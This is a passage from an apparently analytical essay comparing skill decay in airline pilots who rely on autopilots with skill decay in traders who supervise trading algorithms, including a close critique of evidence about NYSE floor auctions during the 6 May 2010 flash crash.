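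Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), dealt with part of that problem by testing 126 randomly chosen captains and first officers from both fleets on a similar approach. Belonging to the long-haul fleet was the best predictor of poor hand-flying. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school. Long-haul pilots might also suffer more from jet lag, but the result agrees with Ebbatson's and is the best evidence that hand-eye skill erodes in working pilots.

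These findings conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. They counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, and a pilot can wobble around the guide beam for several minutes without that happening. The wobble may do no harm on a calm day, but in a gusty crosswind with one engine out, it could use up the margin the pilot needs.

Two other studies suggest that the decline extends beyond one airline or aircraft. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Veillette, in which pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed further from the ideal path than pilots of older aircraft did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell short of the standard for an airline transport licence.

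Rusty pilots can probably recover their control skill quickly. In *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* (Wijlens, 2019), 38 people new to the task learned to hold a simulated aircraft level and repeated it after gaps of up to six months. They lost skill fastest at the beginning, and they relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Novices in a laboratory are a poor guide to how much a veteran forgets, but someone with decades of practice should relearn at least as quickly.

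### What the accidents can and can't show

Accident reports describe what happened in a real takeover, but they rarely show whether the pilot once had the missing skill. Ebbatson recounts an Airbus A321 flight to East Midlands airport in England, whose crew chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the right mode on the flight director and ended up slightly too high, so they switched the director off and continued on basic instruments. The pilot let the speed fall too far and raised the nose so sharply before landing that the tail hit the runway. British investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual skill as a significant factor. The accident is good evidence that the pilot was weak at flying by hand, but the pilot may never have been much better at it.

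Haslbeck and colleagues name Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214 as prominent examples of poor manual skill. In June 2009, ice blocked the Air France aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, the crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots faced false airspeed readings, as pilots did in the simulator five years later. But the BEA, the French accident investigator, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The crash therefore shows the danger of taking over in an unfamiliar situation, and is at least as much a case of skill never acquired as of skill decay.

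Asiana Flight 214 hit a sea wall short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, after the crew let the aircraft get too low and too slow. Three people died. The pilot flying, an experienced captain still training on the Boeing 777, had unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report also blamed the crew for not monitoring the airspeed properly. The pilot's mistakes had as much to do with understanding and watching the automation as with moving the controls.

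Leonidov counted 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight. The reports on 41 of them (56 per cent) cited poor manual skill, wrong control inputs or late recognition of what the aircraft was doing. That category is broad enough to include a pilot who flew well but noticed the problem too late. The count also excludes flights on which pilots took over successfully, so it can't show how often takeovers fail.

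### Tracking and diagnosis at a trading desk

The skills that gave pilots the most trouble have close counterparts in trading. Describing how pilots keep track of an aircraft's position without a map display, Casner told the news service Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it." A trader who unwinds a large position by hand has to do the same with the firm's holdings.

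In the earlier worked example, the trader still has 40,000 unwanted shares, worth $2 million, and has hedged them by selling $2 million of index futures. As the trader sells the shares, he or she has to buy back a matching amount of futures. After another 20,000 shares are sold, only half of the hedge is needed. If the trader forgets to reduce it, $1 million of futures no longer offsets any shares, and a 1 per cent rise in the market costs the firm $10,000. To avoid this mistake, the trader only has to remember the next step while dealing with something else. Four pilots failed to do this when they read out an altitude and did not descend to it.

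The comparison also fits diagnosis well. A frozen price feed is like the faulty heading indicator, because a correct reading is available elsewhere, on another venue's screen or from a broker. Six of the 16 pilots did not look for the correct heading. A price distorted by the firm's own algorithm is more like false airspeed, because every screen shows the same misleading number. Supervisors get more practice with everyday faults than pilots do, but judging by the pilots' refresher courses, such practice may not help with unfamiliar ones.

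The pilots' better results apply less to traders. Flying by hand requires continuous small corrections, which people retain well, but trading by hand involves hardly any. To enter an order on an emergency screen, a trader chooses the account, the instrument, buy or sell, the size and the price, then sends it. These actions are closer to the separate procedural steps that Mengelkoch and colleagues' subjects forgot within four months. Even if the steps are quick to relearn, a trader could need to practise them before an emergency rather than rely on a reminder during one.

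If Casner and colleagues are right about attention, two supervisors with the same job title could also keep very different amounts of skill. A trader who guesses where the algorithm will move its price, and then checks, gets more practice at pricing than one who waits for alerts and responds to them.

### Stopping, scale, changing markets and licences

A trader with a kill switch can often stop trading and take time to catch up, find a colleague who is in practice, or hand the job to a broker. A pilot can't stop flying, and the nearest equivalent, breaking off the landing in a missed approach, is itself demanding. In Casner and colleagues' table, pilots without the flight director made speed errors on 38 per cent of assignments during the missed approach, against 6 per cent during the approach. Cockpit results therefore exaggerate the danger for a firm with no duty to trade. They fit a bank's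 or fund's desk better, because stopping the algorithm there may not end the duty to trade.

Scale, however, makes taking over harder for a trader than for a pilot. A pilot takes over one aircraft, usually with a colleague in the next seat, while a trader may take over hundreds of instruments. If it takes ten seconds to check a share and enter new buying and selling prices, one round of 300 shares takes 50 minutes, and the first prices are out of date long before the last ones go in. Even a trader who had lost no skill could not keep up. A firm that expects one person to replace such an algorithm therefore can't solve the problem with practice, although practice might help the trader choose the ten shares that matter most.

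Markets also change more than aircraft do. A Boeing 747-400 responds to its controls as it did when a pilot first learned to fly it, so the old skill is still the right one, and an examiner can measure any loss against a fixed limit. A trader's old habits may no longer suit the market. But supervision may help traders in a way it doesn't help pilots, because someone who watches algorithms trade every day learns how the present market behaves. The pilot studies can't show how much of that knowledge a supervisor could use when trading by hand, because pilots have no equivalent to learn.

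Finally, pilots must keep proving that they can fly. US pilots who have not flown for six months may no longer fly on instruments alone, though those who fly by sight and without passengers can go almost two years without flying. Airline pilots in the United States and Europe are checked at least once a year, according to Leonidov, although the parts flown by hand are often short. The Airbus pilots tested by Haslbeck and colleagues had four simulator sessions a year. By contrast, the European list of what algorithm staff must know does not mention trading without the algorithm.

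Airline pilots are well placed to keep their manual skills. They learned to fly by hand before they worked with automation, they still land by hand several times a month, and their employers test them. Even so, nine of 57 Airbus pilots strayed outside the licensing limits when the autopilot failed. A trader who has not priced anything by hand for years could well have lost more skill than those pilots, though the consequences are usually milder.

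Firms without such tests have to rely on traders' beliefs about their own skill, and pilots' beliefs about theirs were only partly right. In Ebbatson's study, 77 per cent of pilots thought flying automated aircraft had weakened their manual skill. But the pilots in Gillen's study rated their ability higher than their flying justified. Traders might likewise admit they are rusty and still overestimate how well they would trade by hand.

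## What does research on trading desks show about supervisors' skill and market feel?

Anthropologists and sociologists have sat at automated trading desks and interviewed hundreds of people who work with algorithms. They describe the work closely but rarely measure how well anyone does it, so their studies are better evidence of which skills traders still use than of how well they use them.

### Traders who still argue about prices

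The options market makers whom Souleles watched are at the manual end of the range. He spent two weeks with them at a US firm he calls TradeCo in February 2019, and two more in May. He typed what everyone said for nine or ten hours a day and ended up with about 1,000 pages of notes. His research group also carried out 184 interviews, mostly in Chicago, New York, London and Amsterdam.

The seven traders priced options on 40 to 60 companies. A program they called the scanner looked for good trades, but it depended on the team's view of what a share was worth and who might be on the other side of the trade. The traders formed those views largely by arguing with each other.

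One argument was about the carmaker Tesla, whose shares then cost around $300. A trader thought they were worth $100. The team's leader pointed to slow repairs, doubtful accounting and a large debt due on 1 March, but he was exhausted by a share price that seemed unaffected by bad news. A colleague mentioned that a three-week straddle, a pair of options that gains from a large price move in either direction, cost $15. With the shares at $300, the buyer would profit only if they ended more than $15, or 5 per cent, away from that price. This suggested that options traders expected little to happen. The team thought something might happen when the debt fell due, and risked about $500,000 betting against Tesla. The shares fell by about $40 soon after 1 March, and Souleles thinks the team probably made money.

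Despite all this practice, the leader had lost track of an important number, Tesla's volatility, which is the size of the yearly price swings that option prices imply. When a partner in the firm asked about it, the leader thought it was in the low 40s per cent, but a colleague told him it was in the mid to upper 50s.

Under a common rule of thumb, an option to buy a share at today's price is worth roughly 0.4 × the share price × the volatility × the square root of the time left in years. For a three-month option on a $300 share, this gives 0.4 × 300 × 0.57 × 0.5, or about $34, at a volatility of 57 per cent, and about $25 at 42 per cent. If the leader had quoted from memory, he could have sold the option for about $9 less than it was worth. He was in practice, but his sense of the market was slightly out of date, and a colleague corrected him within seconds.

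This team isn't representative of algorithm supervisors in general. It had outlasted many other groups at the same firm, so its members were probably better than most, and they had never handed the central part of their job to algorithms. The study does show that a heavily automated market still has room for people who price by judgement all day.

### A market that traders see only in part

The TradeCo team could price an option but often couldn't explain the market's movements. When a politician spoke about trade or interest rates, the price of index futures would jump almost at once, and individual shares would follow. The whole market might move 2 per cent within an hour or two. The traders didn't know who made the first purchases or exactly how the movement spread, but they suspected it had little to do with the companies they had studied. They joked that on "Jetski Fridays" a reassuring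 official would lift the market and every American could afford a jet ski, and they printed T-shirts to mark those days.

Souleles calls this estrangement, by which he partly means that fewer and fewer traders are responsible for more and more transactions, and that those who supervise algorithms have less and less control over what the algorithms do together. His evidence for the feeling is strong, but the feeling could have other causes. The leader was betting against a company whose shares rose to about $1,200 by the autumn of 2021, and traders who lose money when a price rises have long complained that the market makes no sense.

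The finding is more worrying for a crisis, when prices fall together. Knowing a company well then helps much less than it does when the company's shares move for reasons of their own. Traders most need to understand how news moves futures and how futures move shares, which is what the team understood least.

High-frequency traders are even further from the market. Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016) argue in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading* that these traders now work through so much technology that they have less access to the market and often lose control of their own tools.

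However, supervisors miss some things that no manual trader could have seen. European rules that took effect in 2007 spread trading in each share over several venues. Brokers then had to compare prices across all of them, and Lange and colleagues note that firms turned to algorithms because people couldn't do this efficiently. Price moves also pass between markets too fast for people to follow. A move in New York takes about 13 milliseconds to affect a related futures contract in Chicago, and the fastest firms react in about eight. A trader who takes over from an algorithm today therefore has a harder job than manual traders did before 2007.

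An event that everyone can see may still be hard to interpret. Seyfert (2016), in *Bugs, Predations or Manipulations?*, examined how people in different positions explain strange trading patterns. A burst of orders may look like a software fault to one person, a rival's tactic to another and illegal manipulation to a regulator. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a program needs to know which it is, because a fault at another firm may pass in seconds, but a rival who has found a weakness will keep exploiting it.

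Automation can take supervisors further from the market while making them much more familiar with their own programs. They watch orders and profits on a screen, hear alerts and grow used to the pace of a normal day. An experienced supervisor may sense that a program is behaving oddly before working out why. That helps them decide whether to stop it, but this sense is no use once the program is off.

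Willems and Hafermalz (2021) describe this dependence well in *Distributed seeing*, a case study of a betting company where sports traders price bets on sporting events. They concluded that traders and algorithms each provide a different, incomplete view of the market, and that the traders had to combine the two views and close the gaps between them. They also judged the change irreversible, because the algorithm and the work had each altered the other.

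If the same is true on a financial desk, switching off the algorithm leaves the trader with only half of the view the two had shared, and with colleagues, screens and routines set up for both halves, so it doesn't bring back the old job. A betting trader soon finds out who won a match, but a share has no final result, so a financial trader gets less feedback on whether a price was right. The betting traders Willems and Hafermalz studied may therefore have found it easier to keep their judgement sharp than financial traders would.

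### Has the skill gone, or has it changed?

Some read this fieldwork as evidence that supervisors have lost their feel for markets and, over time, their trading skills. Others think trading now takes different skills, which researchers will miss if they look only for the old ones.

Borch and Lange (2017) give the clearest support for the second view in *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*. They interviewed and observed high-frequency traders and read the how-to books written for them. The traders used various forms of self-discipline to keep their emotions from interfering with the programs, even though people often justify this kind of trading on the grounds that algorithms have no emotions.

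A good supervisor has learned what bad luck normally looks like and can tell it from a fault in the program, a skill that traders who dealt by telephone never needed. Suppose a program makes money on 55 per cent of its trades, each result is independent of the last, and it trades 1,000 times a day. The chance that five particular trades in a row all lose is 0.45 to the fifth power, or about 1.8 per cent. Over the day, the program will have, on average, about ten losing runs of at least five trades. A supervisor who stepped in after every such run would stop a sound program about ten times a day.

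*Cognition in High-frequency Trading* argues that conscious thought has drawbacks in a very fast market, and that traders actively develop forms of awareness that take those drawbacks into account. It also argues that the algorithms have to be rather stupid, which, together with competitive pressure, limits how fully firms can automate. On this account, people remain useful because they can notice when the world no longer fits a program's simple rules.

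Min and Borch look at the skills of whole firms. They drew on 189 interviews and on fieldwork at the London company whose transatlantic cables broke, and they used two older theories to explain their findings. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first after the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and depend on each other so tightly that people have little time to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more interacting parts. Min and Borch think automated markets are systems of this kind.

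The second theory comes from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and firefighting, where organisations do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Their staff look hard for small failures and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from trouble, and let the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank. Min and Borch recommend these habits to trading firms. But most of these organisations are public bodies without competitors, while caution may make a trading firm slower than its rivals.

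They also point out that a firm that stops its algorithms at the first sign of danger is managing its own risk well, but if many firms do so together, the market loses the buyers and sellers it needs. These firms have become good mainly at stopping, which is little evidence of whether anyone there could sell a large holding by hand afterwards.

The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of taking over from a program. A supervisor may have become much better at stopping and restarting the program but worse at selling a position or quoting a price without it. People who joined after automation may never have learned to trade by hand.

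Even the new knowledge may fail as programs change. In *Technology in Society*, Borch draws on 213 interviews to compare systems whose rules people write with machine-learning systems that derive their rules from data. Staff have little insight into how or why some of the machine-learning systems arrived at a rule, and the risk changes particularly when market conditions shift dramatically. A supervisor who wrote the rules can work out that a program will go wrong if, say, trading volume doubles, but one who can't read the rules has to rely on experience of similar conditions, which is least likely to exist in a crisis.

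### What market feel might consist of

Supervisors and manual traders both say they have a feel for the market, but they may mean different abilities. Part of it is probably recognition, as when a trader notices that orders are arriving in unusual sizes or that a price is slow to recover after a sale. Another part is judging who is selling, why, and how much they have left. Traders in the old pits could look for this in faces and voices, but traders on screens have to infer it from orders or ask a colleague or client. The TradeCo traders thought they were fairly good at guessing what the people opposite them in the order book would do, but nobody checked their guesses.

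Market feel may also include a bodily signal, the unease that comes before a trader can give a reason for it. Kandasamy and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*. They asked 18 male traders to count their own heartbeats without feeling for a pulse, and compared the counts with the true number. The traders counted more accurately on average than 48 men who were not traders. Among the traders, those who counted more accurately tended to make more money and had lasted longer in the job.

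The result is intriguing, but a sample of 18 people provides only weak evidence. If the correlation in a group that small were 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 0.04, almost no relationship, to 0.78, a very strong one. The direction of cause is also unclear. Sensitive traders may survive because they notice their own alarm in time, or years of stressful trading may teach people to notice their hearts. The heartbeat-counting test also partly measures knowledge of one's usual pulse, since a person who knows it can guess well without feeling anything.

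The researchers also did not study how supervising algorithms affects this ability, since the traders in their study were taking risks by their own judgement. If bodily signals do help, the self-discipline that Borch and Lange describe could be a drawback, because people who have trained themselves for years to set their unease aside may be slow to act on it when they have to trade by hand. It could equally make them calmer in a crisis. The heartbeat study doesn't show which effect to expect.

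Researchers could measure market feel more directly by giving traders a problem that requires it. In the earlier worked example, the trader needed to know whether a program's own purchases had pushed up the price. Researchers could replay recordings of rising prices, some caused by one persistent buyer and some by news, and ask traders for the probability that a single buyer was responsible. They could then score each answer by squaring its difference from 1 if there was a single buyer, or from 0 if there wasn't.

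Lower scores are better. A trader who says 80 per cent would score 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, while one who always says 50 per cent would score 0.25. If supervisors averaged 0.24 and people who still trade by hand averaged 0.15, that would be good evidence of a difference in one part of market feel. The test wouldn't measure how well traders act on what they perceive, because a recording doesn't react to their orders.

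### Errors and near misses on the trading floor

Records of mistakes give more direct evidence of performance. Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human Factors in Financial Trading*, sorted trading incidents into the kind of categories that aviation researchers use for cockpit errors. These include slips and lapses, such as typing the wrong size or forgetting a step; situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on and what is likely to come next; and teamwork.

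About 1 per cent of trades led to an incident, and the researchers analysed 750 of these incidents. Slips and lapses contributed to 61 per cent, poor situation awareness to 51 per cent and poor teamwork to 40 per cent. Some incidents had more than one cause. In the most serious incidents, problems with awareness and teamwork were the most common.

In *Near Misses in Financial Trading*, Leaver, Griffiths and Reader (2018) analysed 1,000 cases in which somebody caught an error in time. Slips and lapses contributed to 52 per cent of the cases, and problems with the computer interface to 21 per cent. Teamwork helped to catch the error in 65 per cent of cases, and situation awareness in 46 per cent.

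Small manual errors were frequent, but the worst incidents more often involved someone who didn't know what was happening. This was also the main problem for the pilots who flew without their automation. The correction of the TradeCo leader's volatility figure is an everyday example of how knowing what is happening guards against errors.

The findings on teamwork may be the most relevant to a manual takeover. Colleagues at the next desk can check a trader's orders when one program fails, but they have their own positions to deal with when algorithms withdraw across the whole market. The trader may then lose their help just as the number of manual orders rises.

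None of this shows that supervision caused the errors, because the researchers counted what went wrong without comparing people who had supervised algorithms for years with people who had always traded by hand. The records also depend on what staff notice and report. A badly judged price may never appear as an incident, because the trade went through as intended and lost money. Incident reports therefore record slips and confusion fairly well, but they are a poor way to detect a decline in market feel.

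### Why interviews can't replace a test

The desk studies and incident records don't compare how well the same supervisors trade with their algorithms on and off, which is the comparison that would answer the question. Many experiments study people and algorithms more generally. *Computer trading*, a review for the UK government's Foresight project, covers experiments in which human and robot traders deal with each other. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, set up laboratory markets with only human traders, then replaced some of them with algorithms. When the algorithms posted standing offers to buy and sell, the market as a whole gained more from trading, but the extra gains went to the algorithms and the people were no better off.

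Such experiments show what happens to a market when algorithms enter it. To test whether traders can take over from algorithms, researchers would have to remove the algorithms and recruit participants who had worked with them for years. The laboratory markets of Corgnet and colleagues do show that researchers can run the same kind of market with and without algorithms and measure the difference.

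Interviews can't show how much skill traders have lost, because traders, like the pilots who overrated their flying, may not know. Market feel is even harder to assess this way because traders can't put all of it into words. How well a trader explains recognising a large hidden seller may not show whether they can do it.

Observation has a different weakness, which is that on most days a researcher at a desk won't see anyone take over from the algorithm. When people do have to take over, they may sensibly avoid the task that would reveal their skill, as Tyler Capital's staff did during the cable outage. Observers learn more where part of the work is still manual, as on the New York Stock Exchange floor, where Beunza and Millo did their fieldwork.

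Profits don't reliably show supervisors' skill either. The TradeCo team could have made the same careful judgement about Tesla and lost $500,000 if the shares had risen in March. The result of a single trade depends too much on luck, and a researcher who watches for a month sees too few large decisions to separate luck from skill.

A useful test would put long-time supervisors and practising manual traders in the same simulated market, remove the algorithms without warning, and have both groups sell a large unwanted holding. Researchers could measure how much less the traders received than the price at the start, averaged over many scenarios. If half the supervisors first spent a few days practising by hand, the researchers could also learn how quickly the skill returns. The hardest part would be making the simulated buyers and sellers respond realistically. If the buyers kept bidding whatever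 the trader did, almost anyone could sell the shares, and the test would not show how well supervisors would trade in a crisis.

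## Did manual auctions on the New York Stock Exchange floor help in crises?

The NYSE has come fairly close to running that test in a real market, though nobody has run it in a laboratory. When the exchange automated its trading in 2006, it kept people on the floor who still set prices by hand at certain times of day, and its system handed trading in a share over to them whenever the price moved too fast. Beunza and Millo (2015), in *Blended Automation*, studied the change through fieldwork and interviews from 2003 to 2012. They define "blended automation" as a design that automates a market but preserves people's existing roles and working relationships. They concluded, mainly from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, that such a market copes better with shocks than one without a floor.

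### What specialists did by hand

In 2003 the researchers watched a specialist they call Ryan, who priced his shares in call auctions. In a call auction, orders collect for a while and then all trade at a single price, so nobody gains by rushing. A former specialist described the job as partly crowd control. If three brokers each had 200,000 shares to sell, he would calm them down while he looked for buyers. He would sell a token 100 shares at $20, point out that the next bid was only $19, and ask whether they still wanted to hurry.

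Specialists also gave brokers hints, called "looks", about who was trading. When a broker mentioned a large buy order, Ryan told him that many others were buying just then, so he might prefer to come back later. Another specialist told a broker that there was "lots of machine buying, Morgan's a seller, Merrill has an interest". Some of what traders call market feel was information that colleagues gave each other face to face.

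### Why people and algorithms failed side by side

In 2005, US regulators adopted a rule requiring exchanges to respond to an incoming order within a second during trading hours. A manual auction could take 30 seconds, so the NYSE introduced a system called Hybrid, in which a computer matched orders continuously while the specialist kept holding auctions in the same shares.

Under the exchange's Hybrid system, manual and electronic trading interfered with each other. A specialist would find a buyer for a broker's shares, but the computer had already used up the bid. One specialist complained that "the order walks away from you". Hybrid also took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while its rivals took about ten. Specialists and floor brokers took part in 19 per cent of trading volume in 2006 and 11 per cent in the first half of 2007. The exchange's share of trading in the companies it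 listed fell from 71 per cent in 2006 to 27 per cent in 2009, although cheaper and faster competitors would have taken some of that business anyway.

In November 2008 the exchange launched a replacement, the Next Generation Model, which former and current floor traders had helped to design. People now held auctions only at the open, at the close, in special situations and during disturbances. The rest of the time, the specialists, renamed designated market makers, traded through their own algorithms. The floor's share of volume recovered to 22 per cent in 2009, though much of that probably came from the new algorithms.

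### Practice at the open and the close

The daily auctions kept floor traders in practice, and the traders had good reason to do them well, because the open and close brought in as much as 70 per cent of specialists' income. Beunza and Millo compare this to an army training in peacetime, and to flying, where the pilot handles take-off, landing and turbulence and leaves the rest to the autopilot.

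Floor traders were in a similar position to the airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested. The pilots had kept the skill they used, flying by hand, but were weak at navigating without the computer, which they didn't do regularly. Floor traders practised auctions every day but no longer quoted prices by hand from minute to minute. In a crisis, the exchange asked them to hold an auction, as they had done that same morning, rather than return to quoting by hand. Their practice therefore matched the emergency more closely than a pilot's does.

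A market maker can prepare for the opening auction by reading the overnight news and watching orders come in, but a disturbance in the afternoon comes with little warning, and by then the market maker may be out of touch with the market. In 2009 the researchers spent an hour beside a designated market maker as he watched six screens, and no broker came to talk to him. A manager at the exchange worried that brokers and market makers had stopped helping each other understand price movements during the day.

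That market maker had turned part of his feel for the market into a program. In the past, he said, pointing to his belly, he would see a run of sell orders, then a buy order among them, then another, and know it was time to act. Now his algorithm sent a buy order whenever a share moved more than three dollars from its average price.

The rule is cruder than the judgement it replaced. If a share averages $60, the program starts buying just below $57, whether the selling is nearly over or has just begun. The trader used to wait for the first buyers to appear before acting. He might use that judgement again in an emergency, but his daily auctions would have given him little practice at it, because an auction gathers orders together and hides the sequence he used to watch.

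### How a share switched to manual trading

The switch was called a Liquidity Replenishment Point, or LRP, and the exchange had introduced it with Hybrid. It worked in five steps:

1. The computer matched orders automatically as long as the price stayed within a set distance of recent trades.
2. When the price moved beyond that distance, automatic matching in that share stopped.
3. The exchange went on displaying a price, but nobody could trade at it immediately. Other exchanges and brokers' order-routing programs were free to ignore it.
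4. The designated market maker looked at the unmatched orders, asked brokers whether their clients wanted to trade, added money from his or her own firm if necessary, and set one price for everyone.
5. Automatic matching resumed from that price.

Suppose a share trades at $40 and is allowed to fall by at most one dollar. Someone sends an order to sell 30,000 shares at whatever price is available. The order book holds bids for 5,000 shares at $40.00, 5,000 at $39.50 and 2,000 at $39.00. The only bid below that is a "stub quote" of one cent, which a market maker posts to meet its duty to quote, without intending to trade at that price.

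On an exchange with no limit, the last 18,000 shares sell for a cent each and bring in $180. With a liquidity replenishment point (LRP), the computer stops at $39.00. If the market maker then finds buyers for 13,000 shares at $38.50 and buys the other 5,000 for the firm at the same price, the seller gets $693,000. The computer's stop prevents the sale at one cent regardless of the market maker's skill, but that skill determines whether the price is $38.50 or, say, $37.00.

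The exchange used LRPs repeatedly in the autumn of 2008, when the share prices of financial companies swung wildly after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The worst weeks came before the exchange introduced the Next Generation Model, so manual auctions could evidently take over in a crisis even while Hybrid was failing in ordinary trading. Beunza and Millo don't report how good the resulting prices were.

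### The figures for 6 May 2010

Share prices fell more than 5 per cent that afternoon, and some shares and funds traded at a cent. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. About 15,000 were cancelled on other exchanges and none on the NYSE floor, according to a letter from the NYSE's lawyer quoted by Beunza and Millo.

The zero is right, but several of the figures around it are wrong. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staff of the two US market regulators published twelve days later, counts 20,761 cancelled trades. Beunza and Millo's own table adds up to 20,119 because it leaves out the smallest venues. It also assigns 1,816 cancellations to an exchange called Direct Edge, but the regulators list these as off-exchange trades. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled trades more than 60 per cent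 away from earlier prices, whereas the paper says that the SEC cancelled them and that the threshold was 20 per cent.

Venues handled very different amounts of trading, so the table divides the regulators' cancellations at each venue by the number of trades there between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. The rates are approximate because some of the cancelled trades took place outside those twenty minutes.

| Venue | Trades, 2:40 to 3:00 | Cancelled | Cancelled per 10,000 |
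|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 1,039,233 | 0 | 0 |
| BATS | 1,177,318 | 1,094 | 9 |
| Off-exchange | 1,101,252 | 1,816 | 16 |
| NYSE Arca | 1,110,765 | 4,903 | 44 |
| Nasdaq | 2,052,647 | 12,306 | 60 |

The NYSE's share of all trades rose from 11.7 per cent in the twenty minutes before 2:40 to 14.6 per cent in the twenty minutes after, so it did not get its zero by staying out of the market.

But the venues traded different securities. Of the 326 securities with cancelled trades, 227 were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. The NYSE floor traded only shares listed on the NYSE, and almost all ETFs were listed on NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange. Nearly 83 per cent of the affected securities did not trade on the floor. Beunza and Millo use Arca's cancellations to argue that the floor made the difference, since the two exchanges shared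 an owner and a brand. That comparison is much weaker because Arca listed the securities that were worst affected.

BATS also complicates the argument, because it had no floor and yet its trade cancellation rate was less than a sixth of Nasdaq's. Regulators tentatively attributed this to BATS not renewing stub quotes after someone had traded against them. A small difference in the rules may therefore have prevented many absurd trades without anyone having to exercise judgement.

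The count of cancelled trades also leaves out some of the damage, including probably the best example in the floor's favour. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell to $39 on other exchanges but only to $56 on the NYSE, according to one of its executives. They had been trading at about $60, so the fall to $39 did not reach the 60 per cent threshold for cancellation. Nobody cancelled trades in any of the thirty Dow Jones companies, which include Procter & Gamble, so people who sold at $39 had to accept that price.

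### Skill, a pause, or a duty to quote?

Beunza and Millo argue that floor traders did well because they could make sense of the fall together. As prices dropped, brokers ran to the market makers' posts and conferred. A trader at the Procter & Gamble post recalled that orders elsewhere were six dollars below the previous price, while the NYSE's were one dollar below. No news about the company explained the fall. He said the market makers had to remember that "what's happening everywhere else is not real".

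This account of good judgement is believable, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers were not on the floor that afternoon. They list only two interviews at the exchange in 2010, totalling two hours, and others from 2011 onwards. The interviewees already knew that prices had recovered, and their employer marketed the floor to clients as an advantage.

The number of LRPs also makes it unlikely that people handled most of them. Beunza and Millo report more than 70,000 that day, compared with about 50 on a normal day. That averages about three a second over the whole trading day, far more than any group of people could resolve in 30-second auctions. Most must have ended almost at once without an auction. The regulators counted only those that lasted longer than a second, and found them in about 1,000 securities between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 auctions would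 take just over eight hours, which a few dozen people could share. People could therefore have used judgement in the longer stops, but the short ones, at least, worked simply by making orders wait.

A pause in trading can help even without a trading floor. At 2:45:28 that afternoon, the Chicago exchange's computer stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds, because the next trades would have set off a cascade of automatic sell orders. The price began to recover after the pause. Five seconds is too short for a manual auction, but long enough for programs to send new bids. However, that future is one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world, and an ordinary share might still have no buyers after a pause. A market maker who can telephone possible buyers, persuade them or risk the firm's own money is more useful in that case.

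The duty to quote is another possible explanation. Designated market makers had to stay and commit capital, while some electronic firms left. An NYSE executive told the researchers that people without obligations "come and go as they please", but he said this in 2008, two years before the crash. A duty to quote needn't involve skill, since a program can be obliged to quote too. It also doesn't help much unless it limits how bad the price may be, since the market makers behind the one-cent stub quotes were complying with a duty to quote.

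The NYSE combined the pause, the duty and the practised trader, so its record cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence is strongest for the pause, because pausing also worked elsewhere on the same day. The market maker's skill may have mattered most in shares such as Procter & Gamble, where someone had to judge that $56 was closer to a fair price than $39.

### Did the floor push the trouble elsewhere?

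While the NYSE slowed down, other exchanges kept trading the same shares. In the earlier example, the NYSE stops at $39.00 while its market maker looks for buyers. A routing program set to sell immediately can skip the NYSE and send the 18,000 shares to another exchange, where the only bid left may be a cent. The seller loses almost all the value of the shares, and the NYSE has no trades to cancel because the sale happened elsewhere.

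Staff at the CFTC and SEC reported that some people blamed the exchange's liquidity replenishment points (LRPs), which paused automatic trading, for driving orders to other venues. Others believed that the pauses drew in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The staff left the question open for further study.

Their figures allow a rough check of how LRPs affected trading elsewhere. Other venues cancelled trades in 56 of the 3,277 securities listed on the NYSE, or 1.7 per cent. For Nasdaq-listed securities, which had no LRPs, the figure was 42 of 2,946, or 1.4 per cent. If LRPs had done great harm elsewhere, the NYSE percentage should have been much higher, and if they had calmed the whole market in those shares, it should have been lower. The two groups contained different kinds of company, so these figures could hide a moderate effect either way. But an NYSE listing clearly did not protect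 an investor whose order went to another exchange.

Regulators eventually chose a pause that applied to every exchange. Under "limit up-limit down" rules, no exchange may trade a share outside a moving price band, and if the price stays at the edge of the band, all exchanges pause trading in it. According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, the NYSE objected to giving up its LRPs and told the SEC they had been "a key selling point". The common rule meant that orders could no longer avoid a pause by going to another exchange. It also ended the arrangement that Beunza and Millo had credited in 2010, though designated market makers still ran the auctions that reopened NYSE shares after a halt.

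### Late openings on 24 August 2015

The new rules faced their first major test on a Monday morning when share prices fell sharply around the world. Manual auctions were now part of the problem, because many NYSE shares opened late while market makers worked out a price. The exchange had also suspended its usual requirement to publish estimates of opening prices, and ETFs that held those shares had already begun trading elsewhere.

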